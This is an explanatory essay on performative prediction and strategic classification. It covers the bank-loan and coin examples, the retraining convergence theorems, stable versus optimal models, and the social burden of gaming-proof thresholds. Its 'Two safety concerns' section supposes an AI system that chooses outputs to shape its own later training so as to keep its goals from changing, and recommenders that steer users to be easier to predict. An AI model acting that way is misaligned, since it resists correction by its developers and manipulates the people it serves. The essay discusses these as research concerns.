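# Performative prediction and strategic classification: what they show about AI safety

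## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can make default more likely. If its statistical model rates an applicant as high-risk, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data or outcomes that the model predicts.

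Applicants who learn how the bank's model works may also change their payment patterns to look safer, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate. The applicants' changes are harder to handle because they break the link between financial records and repayment that the model learned from past customers. Researchers call this second problem strategic classification. It arises when people know the classification rule and can change their features (the recorded facts the model uses), with some effort or expense, to get a better result.

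The loan prediction is self-fulfilling, since acting on it brings the outcome closer to it. Video recommendations often work the same way. *Social Prediction*, a research page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a streaming platform that orders videos by predicted watch time. The platform puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top, where users are more likely to watch them. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-negating. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation service recommends a small country road as the fastest route, many drivers take it, and it jams. Some institutions want their predictions to fail. Some US school districts, for example, estimate each student's chance of graduating so that they can help the students with a low chance, and when the help works,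 the low estimate turns out to be wrong.

### Loss, distribution shift and retraining

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning behind most of these systems, a developer fits a model to past cases with recorded features and outcomes. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. With squared loss, for instance, a bank that puts the risk of default at 0.1 incurs a loss of 0.01 (0.1 squared) if the borrower repays and 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the borrower defaults. The developer trains the model by searching for the version with the lowest average loss over a data distribution, which describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs in the population.

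Standard theory assumes that this distribution stays the same whichever model the developer deploys. The assumption is harmless for recognising handwritten digits, and it lets the developer compare a thousand candidate models using one set of old records. Once the model affects the data, this comparison is no longer valid, because the old records show how a candidate would have done in the population that existed under the previous model. The developer needs to know how the candidate will do in the population that results from deploying it.

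Distribution shift is any change in the data distribution between a model's training and its use. It has many causes, such as recessions, and the usual remedy is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one. When the model itself causes the shift, each round of retraining can cause another shift.

Suppose that 10% of applicants would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that the bank charges more when predicted risk is higher, which adds half a point to the actual risk for each percentage point of predicted risk. If the model predicts 10%, then 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After another retraining it predicts 17.5%, and 18.75% default. The gap between prediction and outcome halves each time, and both approach 20%, where they agree. A model that predicts 20% is performatively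 stable, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged.

### From economic forecasts to machine learning

Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service tried to forecast business conditions from regular patterns in a set of curves. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, spent time at Harvard and in 1928 published a book that rejected this kind of forecasting. He thought the economy was too complex for such patterns. He also argued that, even with better data, a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He compared this to the duel between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to guess what the other will do, and he held that the chain of guesses and counter-guesses gets worse with more than two people.

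Voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog, so a published election forecast can move the result in either direction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them to himself, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its own effects. They published an answer for prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon published one for election forecasts the same year.

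Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, present the argument as a drawing. Let ŷ be the published prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y = R(ŷ) be the outcome after people have reacted to it. Draw a square with ŷ along the bottom and y up the side, and add the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where outcome and prediction are equal. The curve R starts on the left edge, so it cannot start below the diagonal, and it ends on the right edge, so it cannot end above it. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the curve must meet the diagonal at some point. There, y* = R(y*), so a forecaster who publishes y* will be right.

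R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once. A forecast that is still accurate after its publication has had its effect is therefore called a fixed-point prediction. In the invented loan example, R(ŷ) = 0.1 + 0.5ŷ, so the fixed point is 0.2. A falling curve also crosses the diagonal, so self-negating forecasts have fixed points too, and Morgenstern's pessimistic conclusion does not follow from his premise.

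An accurate forecast may not exist if the outcome does not change continuously with the forecast. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road when the predicted chance of a jam is at least one half, and all take it otherwise. Any forecast below one half then makes a jam certain, and any other forecast leaves the road clear, so no forecast is accurate.

Even where a fixed point exists, the argument gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct public prediction may exist without forecasters ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise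 well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera also shows why accuracy can mislead. In his model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and some do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone copies others and believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true simply because people act on it, even where no correct private prediction was available.

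According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this body of economics did not influence statistics or machine learning, which came to the problem later, through spam filtering. Email filters worked well until spammers began padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up the telltale ones with punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters, and spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that existing methods for drifting data could not solve this, because they let the distribution change over time but not as a function of the classifier. They described the contest as a game in which each alteration brings the spammer some loss, such as making the message less likely to sell anything, and the spammer stops when the losses exceed the gains.

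In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the players move one after the other. The email provider commits to a filter and the sender reacts to it, so the provider should choose the filter with that reaction in mind. They also did not assume, as much earlier work had, that the sender's gain is simply the provider's loss. A fraudster wants money, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants.

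Most people who face a classifier are not trying to defeat it, but they may still have a reason to game it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions model might use it, and parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads. Even a good applicant, who gains from an accurate decision just as the school does, has a reason to buy the books. The paper connects such gaming with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

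Perdomo and colleagues then modeled how data respond to a prediction without specifying why. They used a distribution map, a function that gives, for each deployed model, the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Gaming is one special case. Another is the jam after the concert, where no driver is trying to fool anything. Because performative prediction includes such cases, Kehrenberg and colleagues deny that it is merely Goodhart's law repackaged. The 1954 setting had a single forecast of a single quantity, whereas here a model makes separate predictions for many people from their features, and both the features and the outcomes can change. Kehrenberg and colleagues date the field from the first appearance of Perdomo and colleagues' paper in 2020.

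### Two safety concerns

When a model's predictions can change the data, the model can reach a low loss by fitting people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the people or the data, which they call steering. If the invented bank predicts a 20% risk of default, its forecast is exactly right and its average squared loss is 0.16. If it instead predicts zero risk for everyone and charges everyone the lowest rate, one applicant in ten defaults. The forecast is now wrong, but the average loss falls to 0.10 because outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rarer. Steering benefits the borrowers in this case, but a lower loss does not guarantee that it will.

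The first safety concern is about recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees. A recommender built to predict clicks accurately, or to get many clicks, might do so by making its users easier to predict or please, for example by narrowing their tastes. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or the users agreeing to it, and the company's own figures would improve.

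The other concern is that an AI system may shape the data on which developers later train it or its successors. Text that a language model writes can end up on web pages that developers collect as training data, and its conversations with users can become training examples. In the milder case, this creates an unintended feedback loop that passes one model's errors or habits to the next. In the more serious case, a system chooses its outputs for their effect on its later training, perhaps to keep its current goals from changing. An oracle AI is a proposed system that only answers questions or makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own. Even such a system makes public predictions, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, once people act on its answers.

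It matters whether training rewards the system for the change it causes. Plain retraining does not, because each round only fits a model to data the developer has already collected. A company that tries several models on live users and keeps the one with the lowest loss does reward steering, even if nobody notices that steering lowered the loss. Retraining can still do harm without this reward. It alone raised the invented bank's default rate from 10% to nearly 20%.

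### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem can show that steering lowers the loss in a certain class of situations, or that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough. Whether a given platform or language model meets the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question.

Training experiments come closer to real systems. A researcher can train a system in a simulated environment where manipulation would be rewarded, and watch whether it learns to manipulate. Such an experiment can show that a training method is able to produce manipulation, but not how strongly real people would react, because the researcher has to write the reaction into the simulation. The experiment in Perdomo and colleagues' paper has this limit, because its starting data are real but the researchers supplied the formula for the response to the model. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method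 on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, they similarly had to guess how hard it is for a spammer to change a review, so they checked how the method performed when the guess was wrong.

Only field measurements can fill that gap, and they sometimes contradict what seems obvious. Wisconsin's public schools used risk scores to direct help to students in danger of dropping out, so the scores should have been self-negating. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that they predicted well and had no effect. Measuring an effect is difficult because the researcher must work out what would have happened without the prediction. Even a large measured effect on users does not by itself show whether the system had learned to produce it or whether it was a by-product of ordinary ranking.

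The citations, stated motives and venues of published work on performative prediction can establish whether researchers have had AI safety in mind, but they aren't evidence about whether recommenders manipulate anyone. A theorem about loans applies to an AI system if its assumptions hold there, even if the researchers who proved it weren't thinking about AI.

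## Theorems on retraining: when it settles, and on what

After a few rounds of retraining, the invented bank's forecasts and its default rate both approached 20%. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which retraining settles like this. They also asked how good the final model is, because retraining can leave a poor model unchanged.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a list of numbers written θ. A data point z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on that point. Write D for the distribution map, so that D(θ) is the distribution that model θ produces. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

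PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, because it makes the predictions and also affects the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model θ* has the lowest average loss on D(θ*), the distribution it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a developer can check for stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better. Checking for optimality is harder, because current data don't show how people would react to a different model.

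### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1. Without a forecast, a coin marked +1 lands heads 70% of the time and a coin marked −1 lands heads 30% of the time. A forecaster gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + θx, where θ sets how far the forecasts depart from even odds. A forecast above 0.5 raises the true chance of heads and a forecast below 0.5 lowers it, so the true chance becomes 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx.

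A forecaster who ignores this feedback sets θ = 0.2, which fits the original coins. For a coin marked +1 the forecast is then 70%, but the forecast has raised the true chance to 74%. Retraining corrects the error by setting each new θ to 0.2 plus one fifth of the old one. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.20, 0.24 and then 0.248, and it tends to 0.25. At θ = 0.25 the forecast and the true chance are both 75%, so the model is stable.

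To find the optimal model, let q be the forecast and p the true chance. The average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is and is largest for a fair coin. The second term measures how wrong the forecast is. Substituting the formulas for p and q gives a performative risk of 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a coin marked +1 | True chance | Performative risk |
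|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, which adds 0.0044 to the loss. But the exaggerated forecast also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the unpredictability term from 0.1875 to 0.1789. This reduction is larger than the added error, so the total loss falls.

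The result also holds when the forecast is self-defeating. If the forecast shifted the coin's odds the other way with the same strength, the stable forecast would be 66.7%. The optimal forecast would be 64.3%, and the true chance under that forecast would be 67.1%. The forecaster does best by understating the chance, because a higher forecast would bring the coin closer to even odds.

### Learning and steering

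Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use, let θ be a candidate to replace it, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the candidate's average loss on the current data. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning lowers the first term, while steering lowers the bracket, the change in loss caused by the change in the data. Suppose the stable coin model is in use and the candidate is the optimal one. On the current data, the candidate has a loss of 0.1944, worse than the 0.1875 of the model in use. Deploying the candidate changes the coins, which lowers its loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833.

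A developer who tests candidates on data already collected will therefore reject the optimal model. Even if someone deployed it, ordinary retraining would move θ from 0.333 to 0.267 in one round and then towards 0.25. The optimal model, with its exaggerated forecast, would come out ahead only in a live trial, because there steering the outcome improves a model's score.

This part of the theory bears most directly on the worry about manipulation. It shows that a false forecast can score best on the developer's own measure because it changes what it describes. How much a firm can gain this way depends on its performative power, the largest average change it can cause in its users' data or behaviour. The split is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, so it can't show that any real system has found a way to steer.

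Much later work looks for performatively optimal models. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that a learner must anticipate its effects on the data to find one, since retraining leads only to stable models. For some kinds of distribution map, they first estimate the map from trial deployments and then compute the model that does best under the estimate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe other methods that deploy slightly altered models and then adjust the model in whichever direction reduces the loss. These methods may be sensible engineering for a bank or a traffic service, but in a recommender they would search for ways to change the users that reduce the loss.

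### The convergence theorem

Retraining settled quickly in the coin example because the coins reacted weakly. To say how weak the reaction must be in general, Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least average distance one must carry the earth to turn one heap into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and φ,

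distance between D(θ) and D(φ) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The coin example has a sensitivity of 0.2, since raising θ by 0.1 changes the chance of heads by 0.02.

The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, forms a bowl with curvature of at least γ everywhere, so the slope at a distance r from the bottom is at least γr. Smoothness means that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.

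Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares what retraining does to two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best fit to D(θ), and G(φ) the best fit to D(φ).

1. By the definition of sensitivity, D(θ) and D(φ) are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart.
2. At G(φ), the average slope of the loss on D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is at the bottom of that bowl. Now keep the model G(φ) but measure its slope on D(θ). The data have moved by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ on average, so by smoothness the slope is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
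3. On D(θ), the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
4. The slope in steps 2 and 3 is the same, so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted parameter range, the slope there need not be zero. An inequality then replaces step 2, and the conclusion still holds.

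When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one model is left unchanged by retraining. Taking φ to be that stable model shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If the factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

### What happens without each assumption

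Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. Each counterexample uses a model with a single parameter θ and an outcome y that depends on θ.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weak the reaction is. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let deploying θ produce y = εθ, with ε > 0. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive and the best fit is θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the best fit is then +1. The model alternates between −1 and +1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable.

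If the loss is not smooth, its slope can jump. Perdomo and colleagues construct a strongly convex loss with a corner, for which the best fit alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) with each retraining. Here ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, so a weaker reaction makes the swings wider.

If the reaction is too strong, retraining can fail to converge. Let the loss be (y − θ)², for which γ = β, and let y = 1 + εθ. Retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, each round adds 1 and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further each round from the stable model at −1.

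If a small change in the model can make the data jump, the sensitivity isn't finite. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road once the forecast chance of a jam reaches one half. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so the retrained model predicts 1. That forecast clears the road, so the next retrained model predicts 0 again.

These cases prove that the theorem needs all of its assumptions. Retraining can still succeed when an assumption fails, and it often does in the same paper's credit-scoring simulation.

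The simulated bank uses 18,357 real loan records, about 45% from people who defaulted, and predicts default by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants can game 3 of the 10 features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they have. After each deployment, every applicant shifts each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that makes them look safer, but their chance of default stays the same. This rule is an assumed best response to the classifier.

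Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. Only one of the values the researchers tried, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. At that value, with features scaled to a standard deviation of one, an applicant facing a weight of 1 would move a feature by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The researchers also tried taking just one small step towards the best fit in each round. This converged for small ε too, although none of the values met the condition in that method's theorem. The conditions are therefore very conservative, at least in this simulation, so a developer whose system doesn't meet them has learned little about whether retraining will settle.

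### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. In a version of the simulation with only two features and a small ε, the stable model was close to the optimum. Miller and colleagues showed that L can be so large that the bound is useless, and that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

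In their example, a single data point z responds to the model, with z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Since ε is below γ/β, the convergence theorem applies, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. The performative risk is −0.25θ². (Only differences in loss matter here, so it does no harm that the loss is negative.)

Suppose the developer starts at θ = 1, where the loss is −0.25. Retraining moves θ to 0.75 and improves the loss on the current data to −0.281. Once the new model is deployed, however, the data change and the loss rises to −0.141. In each later round, the loss again falls in training and then rises by more in deployment. Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the performative risk is at its maximum. In this example, that happens for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

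Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own opinions repeated and take this as confirmation. Similarly, a stable model helped produce the data that now support it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that these data can't refute the model, although a better one may exist. At the invented bank's stable forecast of 20%, its records match the forecast exactly but don't show that only 10% would default at the lowest interest rate.

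A model is stable when the developer, looking at the current data, has no reason to change it. Stability therefore doesn't make a model safe, since the model may already have changed people a great deal or left them worse off. A recommender could be stable after narrowing its users' tastes until they clicked on almost everything it showed them. Optimality doesn't make a model safe either, because it is defined by the same loss, which counts harm to users only if the developer has built that in.

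A small trial before release may not reveal the problem either. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a navigation company that tests a model on some drivers in San Francisco before offering it across the Bay Area. The two groups may react differently to the forecasts. In the worst case, the test group makes the forecasts come true, which the paper calls an empirical echo chamber, while the wider population makes them wrong. The paper proves upper limits on the resulting error. These limits get looser as predictions change more people, so a developer who strongly influences a population can draw less reliable conclusions about it. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records, using predictions that decide which job seekers receive training. The limits get looser as more people receive training. Because these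 limits describe the worst case, they don't show how often trials mislead.

### Populations with memory

The distribution map depends only on the model currently deployed. If a developer deploys the same model today and again in two years, the theory assumes that the data distribution will be the same both times, whatever happened in between. This assumption is a poor fit for people who form habits or slowly learn how a system works.

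In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next distribution depend on both the new model and the current distribution. Retraining has settled when the model is the best fit to the current data and the data no longer change under that model. If ε now bounds both the effect of the model and that of the current distribution, their theorem guarantees convergence when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the original condition.

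In their example, the loss is (y − θ)² and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the current outcome. With ε = 0.6, retraining from θ = 1 gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and never settles. If outcomes depended only on the model and equalled 1 + 0.6θ, retraining would give 1.6 and 1.96 and settle at 2.5.

This is because effects accumulate. If the developer kept one model in place for a long time, the outcome would approach (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4, so raising θ by one unit raises the outcome by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the end. In general, the long-run sensitivity is ε/(1 − ε), and substituting this into the original condition gives the condition Brown and colleagues found. A short experiment on such a population would measure a sensitivity of 0.6 and make retraining look safe.

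Memory doesn't always make convergence harder. Brown and colleagues also study groups that react to new models at different speeds because news of the rules reaches them at different times. In this case, the original condition, ε < γ/β, is enough for convergence. When they ran the credit simulation with three such groups and ε = 25, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed over the first ten rounds. The gap then closed, so anyone who looked only at the final model would have missed it.

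Brown and colleagues look for the single model with the lowest loss after the population has settled under it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this is a limited definition of optimal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to choose sequences of actions, could instead use different models in turn to steer the population. The theorems about a single model don't show how much it could gain by doing so.

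Brown and colleagues note that a developer chooses the loss but has no clear way to verify that the population responds according to a fixed rule, let alone how sensitive that response is. They conclude that their guarantees are "best interpreted in practice as conditional statements".

### Neural networks

Strong convexity is an unrealistic assumption for neural networks, the models behind most current AI, because their loss has many local minima as a function of the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't convex in the parameters. It is also more natural to suppose that people react to predictions, since they rarely see the parameters.

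In exchange, their theorem requires a stricter form of sensitivity. They measure the gap between distributions by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to records that could never occur under another. The credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues does not meet this condition, because each deployment moves its fixed set of records to new values.

The conclusion is also weaker for real networks. Exact convergence requires that, for any two models the developer could choose, some available model gives the average of their predictions. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining comes close to a stable predictor, with the gap depending on how well the networks can approximate the best possible predictions. The original conference version didn't make this distinction, and Mofakhami and colleagues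 have since added a notice pointing to the corrected theorem.

Their experiment uses the same credit data and a small network with six hidden units. Each applicant may replace their gameable features with those of another applicant chosen at random. The chance of replacement is the applicant's predicted risk plus a constant δ, and predictions can't exceed 1 − δ. The theorem for networks applies only when δ is above about 0.67, and retraining did settle in the tests with δ at 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.7 every applicant has at least a 70% chance of replacement, so the prediction can add at most 30 percentage points. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem only where the network has modest influence, and it shows little about large networks whose outputs strongly affect the people who use them.

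### Stability for any distribution map

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) changes what has to be stable, which lets it drop every assumption about how the population responds. Its result covers populations that react strongly, change suddenly or follow no regular pattern.

One reason for the change is that a single stable model may not exist, as with the road that all drivers avoid at once, and another is that it may be too hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard once the reaction is strong enough to break the original condition, even if the loss is strongly convex and smooth. Finding one is then at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large class of problems that always have solutions but have no known fast general method.

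Farina and Perdomo start from online learning, in which a learner chooses a model in each round, then sees a data point and suffers a loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to models is one such opponent, though usually a less hostile one.

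Suppose the developer keeps all T models that the algorithm produced and picks one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that, on the data this mixture produces, no single fixed model has an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than the average regret. The proof splits the mixture's excess loss into the regret and a random error, which arises because the learner gets only one data point from each distribution. The random errors average to zero, so only the regret remains. For convex losses and a standard algorithm, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

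The road example shows how this differs from ordinary stability. Suppose the forecaster predicts the average of all past outcomes, counting a jam as 1 and a clear road as 0. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. Jams occur on about half the days, so no fixed forecast would have done better on those days, and the mixture of forecasts is stable in the new sense. Yet the road jams whenever the forecast is just below one half and is clear whenever it is exactly one half. The forecaster's average performance settles, but the road keeps switching between jammed and clear, and every forecast is still off by about half.

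The theorem guarantees nothing about the last model, which a company would normally keep. It also requires an algorithm with low regret. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use are guaranteed to have low regret for convex losses, so the result doesn't directly apply to neural networks. Their version of retraining fits each new model to all the data collected so far, whereas Perdomo and colleagues fitted it only to the latest distribution.

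Farina and Perdomo present the result as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That is true if a runaway loop means that the developer always has a reason to switch to some other fixed model, but not if the concern is how far the population moves. Take the earlier runaway example, with y = 1 + 2θ and squared loss, and restrict θ to values between −10 and 10. A learner that starts at 0 and fits all past data raises θ by 1 each round until it reaches 10, where the outcome is 21 and the loss is 121. It stays there because 10 is the permitted value closest to 21. Over many rounds the mixture consists almost entirely of this model, so the mixture is stable. The model θ = −1 would have had zero loss. Farina and Perdomo warn that stable solutions can maximize performative risk, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide.

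The theorem also extends to several firms that influence the same population, and to populations with memory. With memory, the data may depend in any way on every model deployed so far, and the guarantee is that no single fixed model would have done better, on average, than the sequence of deployed models on the data that actually arose. The population need not settle. A recommender could narrow its users' tastes a little further every year and still meet this condition, as long as its predictions kept up with them.

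## Theorems on people who game a classifier

The theorems on retraining take a population's response as given and describe it only by its strength. Strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, derives the response from what each person could gain and the effort or money it would take. This can show who is harmed when an institution protects itself against gaming. It also suggests which protections might work on an AI system that games its tests.

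### Who moves first

Hardt and colleagues model classification as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other reacts, as in Brückner and Scheffer's work on spam. The institution publishes a classifier f, where f(x) is 1 if it accepts a person with features x and 0 if it rejects them. Each person then sees the rule and may change x to some other x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth V, people choose the x′ that maximizes

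V·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

In this model, people change their features only when acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The institution tries to match its decisions to people's true labels, which depend on their original features, so faking never makes anyone more qualified.

Suppose an institution accepts applicants by their score, and those with a real score of 60 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.1 for each point they fake, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. (Faking exactly 10 gains them nothing overall, but assume they do it if they need to.) If the institution sets its threshold at 60, everyone with a real score of 50 or more gets in. If it sets the threshold at 70, an applicant at 60 can just reach it, but one at 59 would lose 1.1 by faking the 11 points they need, so they don't. The institution then accepts exactly the people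 who are qualified. Those with real scores from 60 to just under 70 now have to fake to get in, but faking no longer leads to wrong decisions.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general formula for classifiers that add up weighted features, when costs also add up feature by feature. The institution should raise its threshold by the value of acceptance times the most points a person can gain per unit of cost, which is 1 × 10 in the example. With several features, only the one that yields the most points per unit of cost matters, so a single feature that is easy to fake can force the threshold up for everyone.

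The order of moves matters because an institution that only reacts to gaming can settle on a different threshold from one that anticipates it. Suppose there are equally many applicants at each whole-number score, and the institution keeps retraining without anticipating any gaming. At a threshold of 60, it finds a crowd of applicants at exactly 60, most of them unqualified, so it raises the threshold to 61. Applicants adjust their scores to match, and the process repeats one point at a time. At a threshold of 65, the applicants at exactly 65 have real scores from 55 to 65, and slightly more than half of them are qualified. On the current data, raising the threshold again would reject more qualified applicants than unqualified ones, so retraining stops, although the institution still admits everyone with a real score of 55 or above.

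The threshold of 65 is performatively stable, and 70 is performatively optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that performative optimality in general corresponds to the developer's best first move in a Stackelberg game with the population.

Finding the best first move can be difficult when people have many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, people pay the difference when they move to a more expensive set, and the best rule is a threshold on price. For general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, they prove that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make every move free in at least one direction. That fits owning books,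 which cost money to buy and nothing to throw away, but not choosing between two schools, where switching costs something either way.

### What qualified people pay

A qualified person with a score of 60 must incur a cost of 1.0 to reach the gaming-proof threshold of 70, and one with a score of 65 must incur 0.5. At a threshold of 60, neither would incur any cost. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost of reaching the threshold over all qualified people, including those who would decide not to incur it.

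The table assumes 1,000 applicants with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, so 400 of them are qualified.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | 0.28 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 prevents 50 mistakes. Raising it from 65 to 70 prevents another 50 but adds three times as much burden. Above 70, both the institution and the applicants lose.

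Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when it costs more to reach a higher likelihood of being qualified and nothing to move to a lower one. Any rule that is more accurate than the rule that ignores gaming also increases the social burden, and the most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering. They argue that an institution should often choose a rule between these two. In the example, a school might accept 50 unqualified pupils so that many qualified ones don't have to spend money on tutors who teach only exam tricks.

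The burden can also differ between groups. If each faked point costs one group of applicants 0.2 instead of 0.1, its members can gain only 5 points, so a threshold of 70 shuts out those with real scores between 60 and 65. The group's social burden is then 0.25, twice that of the other applicants. At a threshold of 65, the two burdens differ by only 0.03. Milli and colleagues prove that this gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate the result with American credit scores.

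### Gaming and improvement

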